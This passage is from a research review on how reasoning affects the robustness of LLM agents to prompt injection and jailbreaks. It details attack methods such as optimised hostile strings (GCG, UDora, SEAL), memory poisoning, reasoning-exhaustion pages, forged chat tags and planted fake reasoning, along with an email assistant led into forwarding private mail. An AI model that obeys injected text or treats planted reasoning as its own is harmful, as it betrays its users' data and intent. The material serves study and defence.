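On AgentHarm, Ministral tended to write the tool call straight away, even though its prompt told it to reason first. GCG reached 99.4% on Ministral, against 60.8% on Llama, which did reason. This looks like a natural control, because if reasoning protects an agent from a fixed opening, the protection should disappear when the agent doesn't reason, as it did here.

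Without an attack, Ministral failed to do what the attacker wanted in 32 of 176 cases, and GCG reduced that to one. Llama failed in 106 cases, and GCG reduced that only to 69. GCG thus removed 97% of the failures on Ministral and 35% on Llama. This partly answers the objection that GCG had little room to increase Ministral's compliance, which was already 81.8%.

However, the models probably failed in different ways. Ministral failed 32 times, 29 of them on requests with no hint about the first tool. With the hint, it used the target tool in 85 of 88 cases. It was apparently willing to help but often picked another tool, so a string that made it likely to name the target tool was enough. The hint made little difference to Llama, which suggests that most of its failures were refusals, and a refusal is harder to overcome than a wrong choice of tool.

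Comparing Ministral's results across benchmarks removes the differences between models. GCG reached only 50% on InjecAgent and 52% on WebShop, where Zhang and colleagues don't mention the model skipping its reasoning. But those benchmarks have an innocent user and a different goal for the attacker, and Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of runs without reasoning on any of the three benchmarks. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning blocks fixed-opening attacks. A proper control would run the same model on the same requests with reasoning switched on and off.

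### Re-runs with varying reasoning

Zhang and colleagues had the agent always choose its most probable next token (greedy decoding), so a given input always produced the same reasoning. Agents in use often choose tokens partly at random, so their reasoning differs from run to run. Xu, Wang and colleagues repeated the attacks with this randomness in two 2026 papers, *Pair-Aware Optimization* and its companion *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, and added Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba. The table compares their main results with the original ones. It shows UDora's better single mode for the original and the range across modes and papers for the re-runs.

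| | GCG, original | UDora, original | GCG, re-run | UDora, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, Llama | 77% | 93% | 30–31% | 44–48% |
| InjecAgent, Ministral | 50% | 72% | 31% | 27–28% |
| InjecAgent, Qwen3 | – | – | 5% | 3–5% |
| WebShop, Llama | 15% | 57% | 0% | 8–18% |
| WebShop, Ministral | 52% | 82% | 7% | 20–28% |
| WebShop, Qwen3 | – | – | 5% | 7% |
| AgentHarm, Llama | 61% | 89% | 38% | 45–62% |
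| AgentHarm, Ministral | 99% | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| AgentHarm, Qwen3 | – | – | 77% | 81–82% |

UDora still beats GCG on Llama, but both attacks are much weaker, probably because a string fitted to one version of the agent's reasoning doesn't work on the others. Consistent with this, when Xu and colleagues based each update on three sampled responses instead of one, sequential UDora's success rate on AgentHarm with Llama rose from 51% to 62%. On InjecAgent, however, it fell from 44% to 39%, although a difference of five cases in a hundred could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also started from a string they had already optimised on another example, whereas Xu and colleagues started from 25 identical tokens.

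On InjecAgent, targeting the reasoning loses its advantage against Ministral and has none against Qwen3. Qwen3 resists both attacks almost completely there, but both succeed in about four cases out of five when the user is malicious. Xu and colleagues turned off the longer reasoning that Qwen3 learned in training, so the agent wrote only the short thoughts required by its ReAct prompt. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B have no trained reasoning mode. These white-box tests therefore don't cover any model with trained reasoning switched on, which most current agents have.

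The re-runs also cast doubt on the reason for UDora's advantage. Xu and colleagues included REINFORCE-GCG, a GCG variant that drops the fixed phrase and rewards a string according to how harmful the model's actual responses are. It never edits the reasoning, yet it scored 46% on InjecAgent with Llama, level with UDora, and 75% on AgentHarm, where UDora scored 45–51% in the same paper. (The companion paper gives 50.6% for REINFORCE-GCG on AgentHarm, but that row is identical to a UDora row in its appendix and is probably a copying error.) Adapting the optimisation target to what the agent writes may matter more than placing that target in the reasoning.

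The search method also makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues' own attack splits the string in two. It searches for the first part by sampling, without gradients, and then refines the second part with UDora's score. This succeeded in all 100 InjecAgent cases on Llama and 34 on Qwen3. With the two search methods in the opposite order, it succeeded in 55 and 3. Changing the search gained more than Zhang and colleagues gained by changing the target. Neither of the 2026 papers tests a fixed opening with an equally strong search.

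### A fixed phrase inside the reasoning

In most of UDora's benchmarks, an attack only has to cause one wrong action soon after the hostile text appears. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work through many rounds of tool calls. The attacker publishes a malicious tool disguised as a translation utility, with a description that recommends it whenever retrieved text looks corrupted, then plants corrupted text for the agent to find. With most models, the agent fell for this less often as the rounds went on.

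Zhou and colleagues suspected that the agent was no longer mentioning the corrupted text in its reasoning. To test this, they wrote a few words about the corruption at the start of its reasoning and let it continue. With Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised the success rate from close to zero to about 90% or higher in every round. This is direct evidence that a short passage of reasoning can determine the final action, at least in a small model when the tool description already recommends that action.

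An outside attacker can't write in the agent's reasoning, so SEAL optimises the planted text until the agent produces a target phrase itself. It uses the same loss as GCG, but the target is the opening of the agent's reasoning rather than the opening of its answer. A fixed phrase can evidently work on an agent that reasons first, provided the phrase is a natural way to begin reasoning. *OTora* (2026) lets the target phrase change with the agent's responses.

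Zhou and colleagues tested the attack in seven scenarios, placing the corrupted text in a different round each time and measuring how often the agent called the malicious tool in that round. A simple average of their results gives 77% for SEAL on Qwen-2.5-7B and 90% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 13% and 45% for UDora, which they adapted to the task. On Llama, the disguised tool with no optimisation averages 72%. An attack fitted to the agent's reasoning at one moment can be less effective than a plausible tool description once the context changes.

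Zhou and colleagues also report that planted text optimised on these small models still worked on much stronger ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### The email assistant

The attack on the AutoGen email assistant did not need access to the model's weights. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, whose API returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Zhang and colleagues replaced tokens in the hostile string at random and kept a change if it raised the position score for the tool that fetches emails. In the run they logged, the assistant fetched the last five messages, compiled their contents and sent them to the attacker, despite instructions not to leak private information. The researchers had optimised the string only to trigger the fetching step, and the assistant took the other steps because it followed instructions in the email.

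This shows that the attack is possible, but Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for it. They also acknowledge that UDora may fail when an interface returns only text. If a hosted model conceals its raw reasoning, an attacker can't carry out the first step and would have to prepare the string on another model. They give one example of such a transfer, in which strings optimised on Llama worked on Perplexity's web search agent.

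### Disturbing the reasoning through memory

In *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) present JailAgent, an attack that manipulates an agent through its memory, the store of past examples it consults, and leaves the user's prompt unchanged. They assume the attacker can add a few entries to this store but can't see inside the model.

The attack has three stages. The first finds the words in the user's request that matter most by masking phrases one at a time and measuring how much a local stand-in model's predictions change. The second uses synonyms and antonyms of those words to generate misleading memory entries, and trains a small scoring model to prefer them to accurate ones. The scoring model picks the highest-ranked of several candidate answers. This step seems to require more control over the agent than the ability to write to its memory. The third stage adjusts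 the numerical representation of the chosen words so that they retrieve the poisoned entries instead of the harmless ones.

Mao and colleagues tested newer and larger models than Zhang and colleagues. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, human reviewers judged the attack successful in 66% of cases with GPT-5 and 72% with Gemini 3.0 Pro. On a benchmark of hospital records, the figure for GPT-5 was 89%. Mao and colleagues give some of their improvements over earlier attacks in relative terms. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 retrieved poisoned entries in 70.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the earlier method AgentPoison. They report this difference of 12.6 percentage points as a gain of 21.97%.

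An attack can count towards these rates without the agent doing anything harmful. Mao and colleagues set out to disturb the agent's decisions while leaving its final result correct, and GPT-5's accuracy on StrategyQA fell only from 80.8% to 79.9% under attack. In their main example, an agent had to name the tool that a person in a video mainly used. The poisoned memory referred to a mysterious tool that no frame showed. The agent speculated about this tool at some length and then gave the correct answer, a rake. The attack still counted as a success on all three of the paper's measures. It would be a failed attack by UDora's standard, which requires the agent to call the attacker's tool.

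## Experiments that vary the amount of reasoning

The optimised attacks ran against agents that always reasoned in the same way, so their results can't show whether more reasoning would have helped. Other experiments keep the attack the same and vary the reasoning budget. The two main studies date from 2025 and used models now far behind the strongest ones. Similar tests on newer models have since produced weaker and less consistent results.

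### o1-preview and o1-mini

Zaremba and colleagues ran o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, at several levels of reasoning. They did not train the models against the attacks. In most tests they also varied the attacker's resources, so they could compare extra effort by the attacker with extra reasoning by the model.

The clearest results come from mathematics. As in the earlier multiplication example, the model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked block of text from the attacker, who wanted it to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the block with worked examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. In another, adaptive attack, a second reasoning model wrote an attack, saw the target's response and tried again, up to 25 times. Adding worked examples made the first attack more successful, but for any given number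 of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

More reasoning did not always make attacks less successful. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, became more successful as reasoning increased, and then declined. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with almost no reasoning can't follow the attacker's pattern. Attacks that require an agent to take several steps, such as finding five messages and forwarding them, may also fail when the agent reasons very little.

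The test closest to the email assistant used web pages. The model received a factual question and a page that contained the answer, along with inserted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". More insertions made the attack stronger. In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero, and results were similar in a version with a series of search results. However, a demand for one out-of-place word is probably easier to recognise as hostile than a plausible request to forward an email.

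### Misuse requests

The rule in those tests made the right response clear, but the right response to a request for harmful information is often less clear. When the adaptive attacker could rephrase such a request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually removed any sign of bad intent early on, and answering the rephrased request might not break the model's rules.

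The grading was also uncertain. In one example, the model answered a question about how people plagiarised in previous years with a general description of copying without attribution. The automatic grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, but Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in it. A flat success rate on such requests may therefore reflect a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy more than a failure of reasoning.

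More reasoning did help against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It also helped somewhat against 40 human red-teamers, who attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
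|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful prompts from other levels that also worked here | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level doubled the average number of attempts per success, from 11.0 to 22.6, but the success rate remained well above zero. The averages are imprecise because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a level had the same independent chance of success, the gap between the lowest and highest levels would be about twice its standard error. The three middle levels are indistinguishable on the number of attempts.

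Later work on misuse has found little benefit from longer reasoning. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and two of its attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) suggests that longer reasoning adds little because models tend to settle on refusal or compliance in a short opening and then continue without reconsidering. More reasoning even weakened refusal when Zhao and colleagues placed puzzles before harmful requests.

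### Soft tokens and images

A model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. In a soft-token attack, someone with white-box access skips the text and sets these numbers directly, using gradients to find the most effective values. No outsider could do this through an ordinary interface, so the attack is useful mainly as an estimate of the worst case.

Zaremba and colleagues collected samples of the model's reasoning on mathematics problems and optimised the vectors to make that reasoning, followed by the attacker's answer, as likely as possible. They then tested the vectors on new problems. With no limit on their size, a few vectors brought the success rate close to 100%. Some grew to more than 1,000 times the size of a normal token's vector, so the researchers also tested a version that limited them to the average size.

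Even here, more reasoning helped on nearly all the tasks, although attacks that used enough size-limited vectors still worked quite well at the highest levels of reasoning tested. The model did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

Longer reasoning helped less against attacks on images. Pictures altered to fool a different model also fooled a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. This fits the argument of McDonald and colleagues that reasoning helps only if the model can still follow instructions on the attacked input. In their tests, an open vision model built on gpt-oss 20B gained little from longer reasoning at first, but gained significantly after they retrained its image-processing component on attacked pictures.

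### Budget forcing on open models

OpenAI did not explain in detail how it varied the amount of reasoning. Wu and colleagues used a public method called budget forcing on 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The experimenter sets a number of tokens for the reasoning. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches that number, the software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and a phrase that introduces the final answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning sooner, the software inserts "Wait," to make it continue.

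For prompt injection, each of 500 prompts contained a main task, text to work on, and an unrelated question hidden in that text. One asked the model to interpret a law on financial reporting, and the text about the law ended by asking what a book is primarily made of. The prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the text. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, ignored the hidden question about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its resistance to revealing a secret from its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. On harmful requests, results barely changed with the amount of reasoning, as with o1.

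Budget forcing changes more than the length of the reasoning. At 100 tokens, the software probably cuts the model off mid-thought, which may make it perform worse than a model trained to reason briefly. When the software adds "Wait," to lengthen the reasoning, it also prompts the model to reconsider, and such prompts sometimes help models correct themselves regardless of length. The rise from 35% to 75% therefore combines several effects.

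### Scoring the trace and the tool calls inside it

Wu and colleagues then scored the same kind of test by what appeared in the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. The trend reversed, with robustness falling as the reasoning got longer, which they call an inverse scaling law. R1-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, kept its reasoning trace free of the injected content about 90% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and less than 20% with 16,000. Longer traces also leaked more secrets and harmful information.

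Part of this is nearly automatic, because 100 tokens leave little room to mention anything. A model that worked out that books are made of paper but decided to leave this out of its answer would presumably also count as a failure. Hiding the trace makes secrets in it harder, but not impossible, to steal. In a red-teaming contest that Wu and colleagues cite, participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

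Another experiment covered agents that can act before they finish reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, avoided harmful tool calls in its reasoning 100% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000. These calls were simulated. The models had no built-in way to use tools while reasoning, so they were prompted to write calls between special markers. The experiment shows that a model may write more harmful calls when it has more tokens to reason with, but a model trained to use tools might behave differently.

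| What counts as success for the attacker | Model | Success with 100 tokens | Success with the largest budget reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer responds to the injected question | QwQ-32B | about 65% | about 25% (16,000 tokens) |
| The reasoning contains the injected content | R1-Qwen-14B | about 10% | over 80% (16,000 tokens) |
| The reasoning contains a harmful tool call | Phi-4-reasoning | 0% | about 13% (8,000 tokens) |

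These results are compatible because they count different events. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to write something bad, as the accumulation bound implies, and more chances to correct it before the final answer. The first row of the table includes the effect of those corrections, but the other two don't, because once someone has read a secret or an email has gone out, nothing the model writes can undo it.

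An email assistant falls between these cases. It usually acts several times in one run, and reasoning can protect it only after it reads the hostile email and before it makes the next harmful tool call.

### Tests on newer models

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.6-Terra as an agent at three effort settings. Their attacker was a small language model, trained with a reward each time its injected text worked. Training it directly against GPT-5.6-Terra failed because no attack succeeded, so it received no rewards to learn from. They therefore trained it first against two weaker OpenAI models, then against GPT-5.6-Terra at the middle setting.

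The test had 560 cases with ten injections each. The table shows the share of injections that worked and the share of cases in which at least one worked.

| Effort | Per attempt, all cases | Within ten, all cases | Within ten, GitHub | Within ten, daily life | Within ten, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% | 62.8% | 44.5% | 38.3% |
| Middle | 18.3% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
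| High | 17.6% | 43.6% | 61.1% | 41.0% | 28.9% |

More reasoning effort lowered the attacker's success rate slightly overall, mostly in the shopping cases, but the rate stayed far above zero. The choice of model mattered much more. Against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the same family, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in only 7.3% of cases. The attacker had never trained on that model.

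The attacks may explain the difference from the o1 results. The trained attacker had learned to keep the user's task and add the harmful action as a required first step. An agent that reasons carefully about how to serve the user could still take that step, because the injected text changes what the user seems to want. In the arithmetic tests, by contrast, the model only had to remember which block to ignore.

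Other models can become less safe when they reason. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated banking, messaging, office and travel services. They replayed each run up to the point where the agent first read the injection, then had the agent continue from there several times with thinking off and several times with thinking on. The table shows how often the agent took the attacker's action.

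| Model | Services | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and messaging | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and messaging | 13% | 12% |

Nemotron could be another model that needs some reasoning to carry out the attack at all, which would explain its increase. That explanation fits Gemini less well, since Gemini already complied in most runs without thinking. All the starting points came from runs by Qwen3-8B without thinking, so the other models had to continue from a history they had not written.

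Jia and colleagues also measured how much of the outcome was already fixed when the agent read the injection. If *p(s)* is the chance of compliance from starting point *s*, and ȳ is the average over all starting points, this share is

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

*V* is 1 if the agent always complies from some starting points and never from the others, and 0 if its chance of complying is the same from all of them. For Qwen3-8B, *V* fell from 0.91 without thinking to 0.62 with thinking, so the outcome depended more on what the agent happened to write after reading the injection.

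To check whether the written reasoning mattered, they cut traces partway through and had the agent continue several times from each cut. In banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of the variation that had still been open, and the first 70% settled 62%. This is good evidence that the trace has more than a little effect on the action, at least for the Qwen3 models they tested this way.

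Reasoning length was not the main factor in how much thinking reduced attack success. Qwen3-8B reasoned for about as long when an injection posed as a message from the user (a median of 1,145 tokens) as when one told it to ignore its instructions (1,202 tokens). Turning thinking on cut the success rate of the first injection from 60% to 38%, but that of the second only from 36% to 29%. Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent has more to weigh when two requests both seem to come from its user, but they did not test this explanation.

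Small tests of this kind are unreliable. With thinking on, two runs from the same starting point gave the same outcome in only 65–94% of cases, depending on the setting. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), for example, reports that attacks on an Indian model, sarvam-105b, succeeded in 7 of 24 cases without thinking and 4 of 23 with it. The apparent benefit came entirely from the pilot, where attacks succeeded in 5 of 12 cases without thinking and 1 of 11 with it. In the follow-up, the counts were 2 of 12 and 3 of 12.

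### What a larger budget changes in an agent

Raising a model's reasoning budget does not always make it reason more. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of 420 tokens of thinking per turn with a budget of 32,000 per request, and 387 with a budget of 4,000. It rarely came near either limit. Researchers who compared attack success at those two settings would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect.

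When a higher setting produces more text, the agent may also take more steps. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that extra effort on one benchmark made the reasoning longer but left the number of turns about the same. On a set of software repair tasks, the number of turns rose too. An agent that takes more steps may read more tool results, any of which could contain an injection.

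*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested how an injection's position affects its success. The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model without trained reasoning, on 20 scenarios. Rashidi placed the injection in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. The success rate fell from 60% at the first position to 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and zero at the last two. Rashidi's counts show that it fell mostly because the agent finished before it reached the hostile text.

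| Position of the injection | Never reached | Reached and resisted | Attack succeeded | Success when reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st tool call | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| 2nd | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 3rd | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| 4th | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5th | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

No task needed more than three tool calls, so an agent had to do unnecessary work to reach the last two positions. Resistance may also increase later in a run, but the last four rows include only 19 runs that reached the injection, too few to tell.

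Changing the maximum number of turns made almost no difference. With limits of three, five and seven, attacks at the first position succeeded in 60%, 60% and 65% of scenarios, and the rates at the second and third positions did not change. (An overview diagram in the paper gives 10% for the limit of three, but the detailed results and text give 60%.) The agents usually stopped well before the limit, so these results are weak evidence about longer tasks, in which a higher limit would let agents read more.

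Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, never followed an injection. With the injection in the first position, it made no tool calls in nine scenarios and resisted in the other eleven. An agent can therefore have a rate of zero partly because it does less work.

### Making the model think less

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and combined it with 64 worked examples of the behaviour they wanted. This "think less" attack greatly reduced o1-mini's reasoning and succeeded more often than the examples alone, but it was less effective on o1-preview. The researchers also checked whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the reasoning. Most had not, and a few had lengthened it.

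An attack on DeepSeek-R1 instead made the model stop without giving any answer. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposed that the hostile prompt makes the model write its end-of-reasoning marker too early, so that the model treats its answer as part of the reasoning and leaves the answer itself empty. *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) objected that this explanation lacked experimental support and proposed a revised mechanism. An email assistant that failed this way would leave the urgent mail unanswered, but it wouldn't send anything to the attacker.

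A "think less" attack shortens the agent's reasoning, so a company can count the reasoning tokens, even when it can't read them, and flag any run with unusually few.

### Making the agent think more

Unusually long reasoning can also be a sign of trouble, as o1's longest traces showed. The adaptive attacker in those tests sometimes found ways to distract the model with unrelated work. In *OTora*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the attacker's goal is to make the agent take so long, or cost so much, that it is no longer useful, even though it completes the user's task correctly.

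The attack has two stages. First, the attacker optimises a short string, much as UDora does, until the agent opens a web page the attacker controls. Second, the attacker puts a hard problem on that page, which takes up reasoning immediately, and an instruction that encourages the agent to keep reasoning at length afterwards. A ReAct agent rereads its whole history at each turn, so one visit can slow every later step.

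The researchers search for an effective page by running the agent on several candidates and having a language model write variations of the best. Their score rewards extra reasoning per turn, a correct final result, and consistent behaviour across repeated runs. When they rewarded only extra reasoning, the attack took effect in 52% of runs on a shopping agent, compared with 92% when they used the full score.

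The next table gives the results for an email agent. The last column approximates the success rate of the whole attack when the string arrives in material the agent reads. It is the product of the success rates of the two stages, an approximation the researchers use themselves.

| Model | Normal time | Time under attack | Increase in reasoning tokens | Task accuracy, normal and under attack | Estimated success of both stages |
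|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17 s | 182 s | 5.3 times | 93%, 93% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 s | 335 s | 9.9 times | 95%, 96% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s | 320 s | 9.3 times | 96%, 96% | 83% |

The lower estimate for GPT-3.5-Turbo comes mainly from the first stage, in which the attacker had only black-box access to that model but could use gradients for the other two. All the figures are approximate. For the Llama shopping agent, the paper's main results give a first-stage success rate of 93–95%, while a separate comparison gives 74%.

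A developer could limit the reasoning budget, filter out irrelevant material, or stop runs that take unusually long. *OTora* warns that these measures can interfere with genuinely hard tasks, and that an attacker who adds only a little delay at each step may evade them. A strict limit has another drawback if the agent resembles o1 or QwQ-32B, since those models were easier to manipulate when they had less room to reason.

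## Experiments that plant text resembling the agent's own reasoning

An attacker can also write text that imitates the agent's own reasoning. The stranger's email might contain a paragraph that reads as if the assistant had already considered the request for private mail and decided that the user wanted it sent. This kind of thought injection can work only if the agent mistakes the paragraph for its own reasoning and tends to act on its reasoning's conclusions. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately.

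### A small request before the harmful one

In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) studied a "foot-in-the-door" attack, named after the finding in psychology that people who grant a small favour are more likely to grant a larger one. They took 510 harmful requests from InjecAgent and added a harmless one to each, such as a sum for a calculator. To see what the agent's written thoughts contributed, they wrote its first thought for it in some runs. This was either a "harmful thought", which stated an intention to carry out the harmful request, or a "harmless thought", which mentioned only the harmless one. The table shows the attack success rate among valid runs, those in which the agent's output had the expected format.

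| | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 30.3% | 70.5% | 57.5% | 9.3% | 41.9% |
| With a sum, no calculator available | 49.3% | 78.9% | 59.0% | 40.5% | 56.9% |
| With a sum, calculator available | 71.8% | 96.0% | 93.9% | 65.5% | 81.8% |
| With a sum and a harmless thought | 96.4% | 96.5% | 95.9% | 83.3% | 93.0% |
| Harmful request and a harmful thought | 98.3% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 95.4% | 87.8% |

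The small request nearly doubled the average success rate. It helped even when the agent had no calculator, although the calculator worked better than the average missing tool. Across eight different missing tools, the success rate averaged 47%, and both Llama models complied slightly less often than with the harmful request alone.

For Llama-3.1, the table understates the effect of adding a small request. Nakash and colleagues describe the share of valid runs as similar across conditions, but only 51% of Llama-3.1's runs were valid with the harmful request alone, versus 89% with a small request added. Across all runs, the small request raised the success rate from about 36% to 81%.

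Nakash and colleagues think that a ReAct agent checks whether an action is safe mainly while writing its thought, and seldom reconsiders afterwards. The high success rates after a harmful thought support this. The results for the harmless thought are weaker evidence, because it raised the average success rate from 82% to 93% in these attacks but lowered it from 80% to 76% in a second set aimed at stealing data.

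The small request might also work independently of the agent's thoughts, because an agent that accepts one instruction from a web page has started to treat the page as a source of instructions. The effects of ordering fit this explanation quite well. Placing the harmless request before the harmful one in the text, rather than after it, made a difference of 13 percentage points, while having the agent carry out the harmless action first made a difference of only 5. If the agent were building up a habit of compliance, the order of its actions would probably matter more.

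These were 2024 models without trained reasoning, and no outside attacker could have written their thoughts. But in a chat, a malicious user can put fake reasoning in the message. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered reasoning that models had displayed to the user and pasted it back in with a harmful request. OpenAI's o1 refused about 98% of their requests without the altered reasoning and, in some cases, fewer than 2% with it.

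### How a model recognises its own reasoning

The software that runs a model tags each part of the context to show whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models identify the source of a text mainly by its style, even when the tags indicate a different source. The paper calls this role confusion.

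The attack uses a second language model to write a passage that imitates the target's reasoning style and concludes that the harmful request is allowed. The passage is placed in a user's message or a tool result, without reasoning tags. The chat experiments used 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models that complied with at most 4% of them under ordinary attacks. With the fake reasoning, o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models complied 17–52% of the time.

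They then had agents summarise 100 web pages, each with a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. With the command alone, agents tried to upload the file on 0–2% of the pages, except for gpt-oss-20b, which tried on 26%. When a paragraph of fake reasoning followed the same command, the rates rose to 56–70%.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. In the chat test, absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Wording had a much larger effect. The next table gives the results after a language model rewrote the fake reasoning to remove particular features of its style.

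| Change to the fake reasoning | Score as the model's own reasoning | Attack success rate per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural replaced | 75% | 58% |
| One common two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into normal prose | 42% | 26% |
| All features of the style removed | 20% | 10% |

Ye and colleagues label these results as gpt-oss-20b's, but the 61% and 10% match their averages over all the models, and elsewhere they report a figure above 80% for gpt-oss-20b. So the label or some of the figures may be wrong.

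The score in the middle column comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. To train it, Ye and colleagues placed identical passages of ordinary web text inside different tags, so that the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token *t* with internal state *h_t*, the score is

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

or the probability the probe gives to the token being part of the model's reasoning. In a conversation about gardening, the model's real reasoning scored 85% with the correct tags and 83% with no tags at all. It still scored 85% when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as the user's. Since the probe had learned only from tags, this suggests that reasoning style and reasoning tags have much the same effect on the model's internal state.

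Attacks with higher scores succeeded more often. Among chat attempts, 9% of those in roughly the lowest-scoring fifth succeeded, compared with 90% of those with the highest scores.

However, this comparison pools the original passages with the restyled ones, so it may mostly repeat the finding that restyled passages fail. A test on ordinary injections is more convincing. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command inside 212 different wrappers, some of which declared that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time where it scored highest. The score still predicted success after they controlled for the role each wrapper declared.

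### Forged tags

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) found in *ChatInject* that forged tags make an attack much more likely to succeed, which suggests that style is not all that matters. Across six open models, a plain injected instruction succeeded in 15% of InjecAgent cases and 5% of AgentDojo cases on average. The same instruction inside forged copies of the target's own system and user tags succeeded in 46% and 32%. A forged conversation, in which a user gradually persuades an assistant to agree, raised the InjecAgent figure to 52%.

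The attack often depended on using the target model's own tags. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 carried out the injected instruction in 57% of cases with its own tags, but in at most 0.3% with any other model's. When Chang and colleagues replaced the letters in the tags with lookalike characters, the attack's success rate against Qwen3 on AgentDojo fell from 55% to 17.5%, the same rate as for the plain instruction.

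They also put reasoning tags around a single word of agreement. On the three models with such tags, this changed the attack's success rate by −3 to +12 percentage points. Nearly empty reasoning tags can therefore help an attacker, but far less than forged user and system tags do.

These results are compatible with a weaker version of role confusion, in which models use both style and tags as cues but different models weight them differently. A model also cannot tell a forged tag from a real one if the software converts the attacker's characters into the same special tokens it uses itself.

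Where the text is planted also matters. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a first-person reason for leaving a name off a list and put it in three different places. Models treated it as the user's wish when it was in the user's message, and described it as something in the assistant's reasoning section when it was in the system prompt. They adopted it as their own decision only when it was inside the real reasoning trace. This was a small case study with very short texts, but it shows that first-person wording isn't always enough to make a model treat planted text as its own reasoning.

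### Fake reasoning in 6,000 chats

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested tags and style on much newer open-weight models. In the first study, the attacker was the user. The system prompt contained 150 invented customer records, with names, balances and Social Security numbers, and prohibited the model from sharing them. Each user message contained a short planted text followed by a request for customer data. The models had refused every such request in preliminary tests without planted text.

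The researchers wrote 100 messages of three types. "Social engineering" messages claimed that the assistant had already verified the user or that a manager had approved the request. "Technical" messages exploited the structure of the model's output, for example by nesting blocks of reasoning. "Memory poisoning" messages imitated notes or logs from earlier in the session. They ran each message ten times with reasoning tags and ten without on each of three models, for 6,000 runs in total. A run counted as a success if any complete value from the records appeared in the reasoning or the answer.

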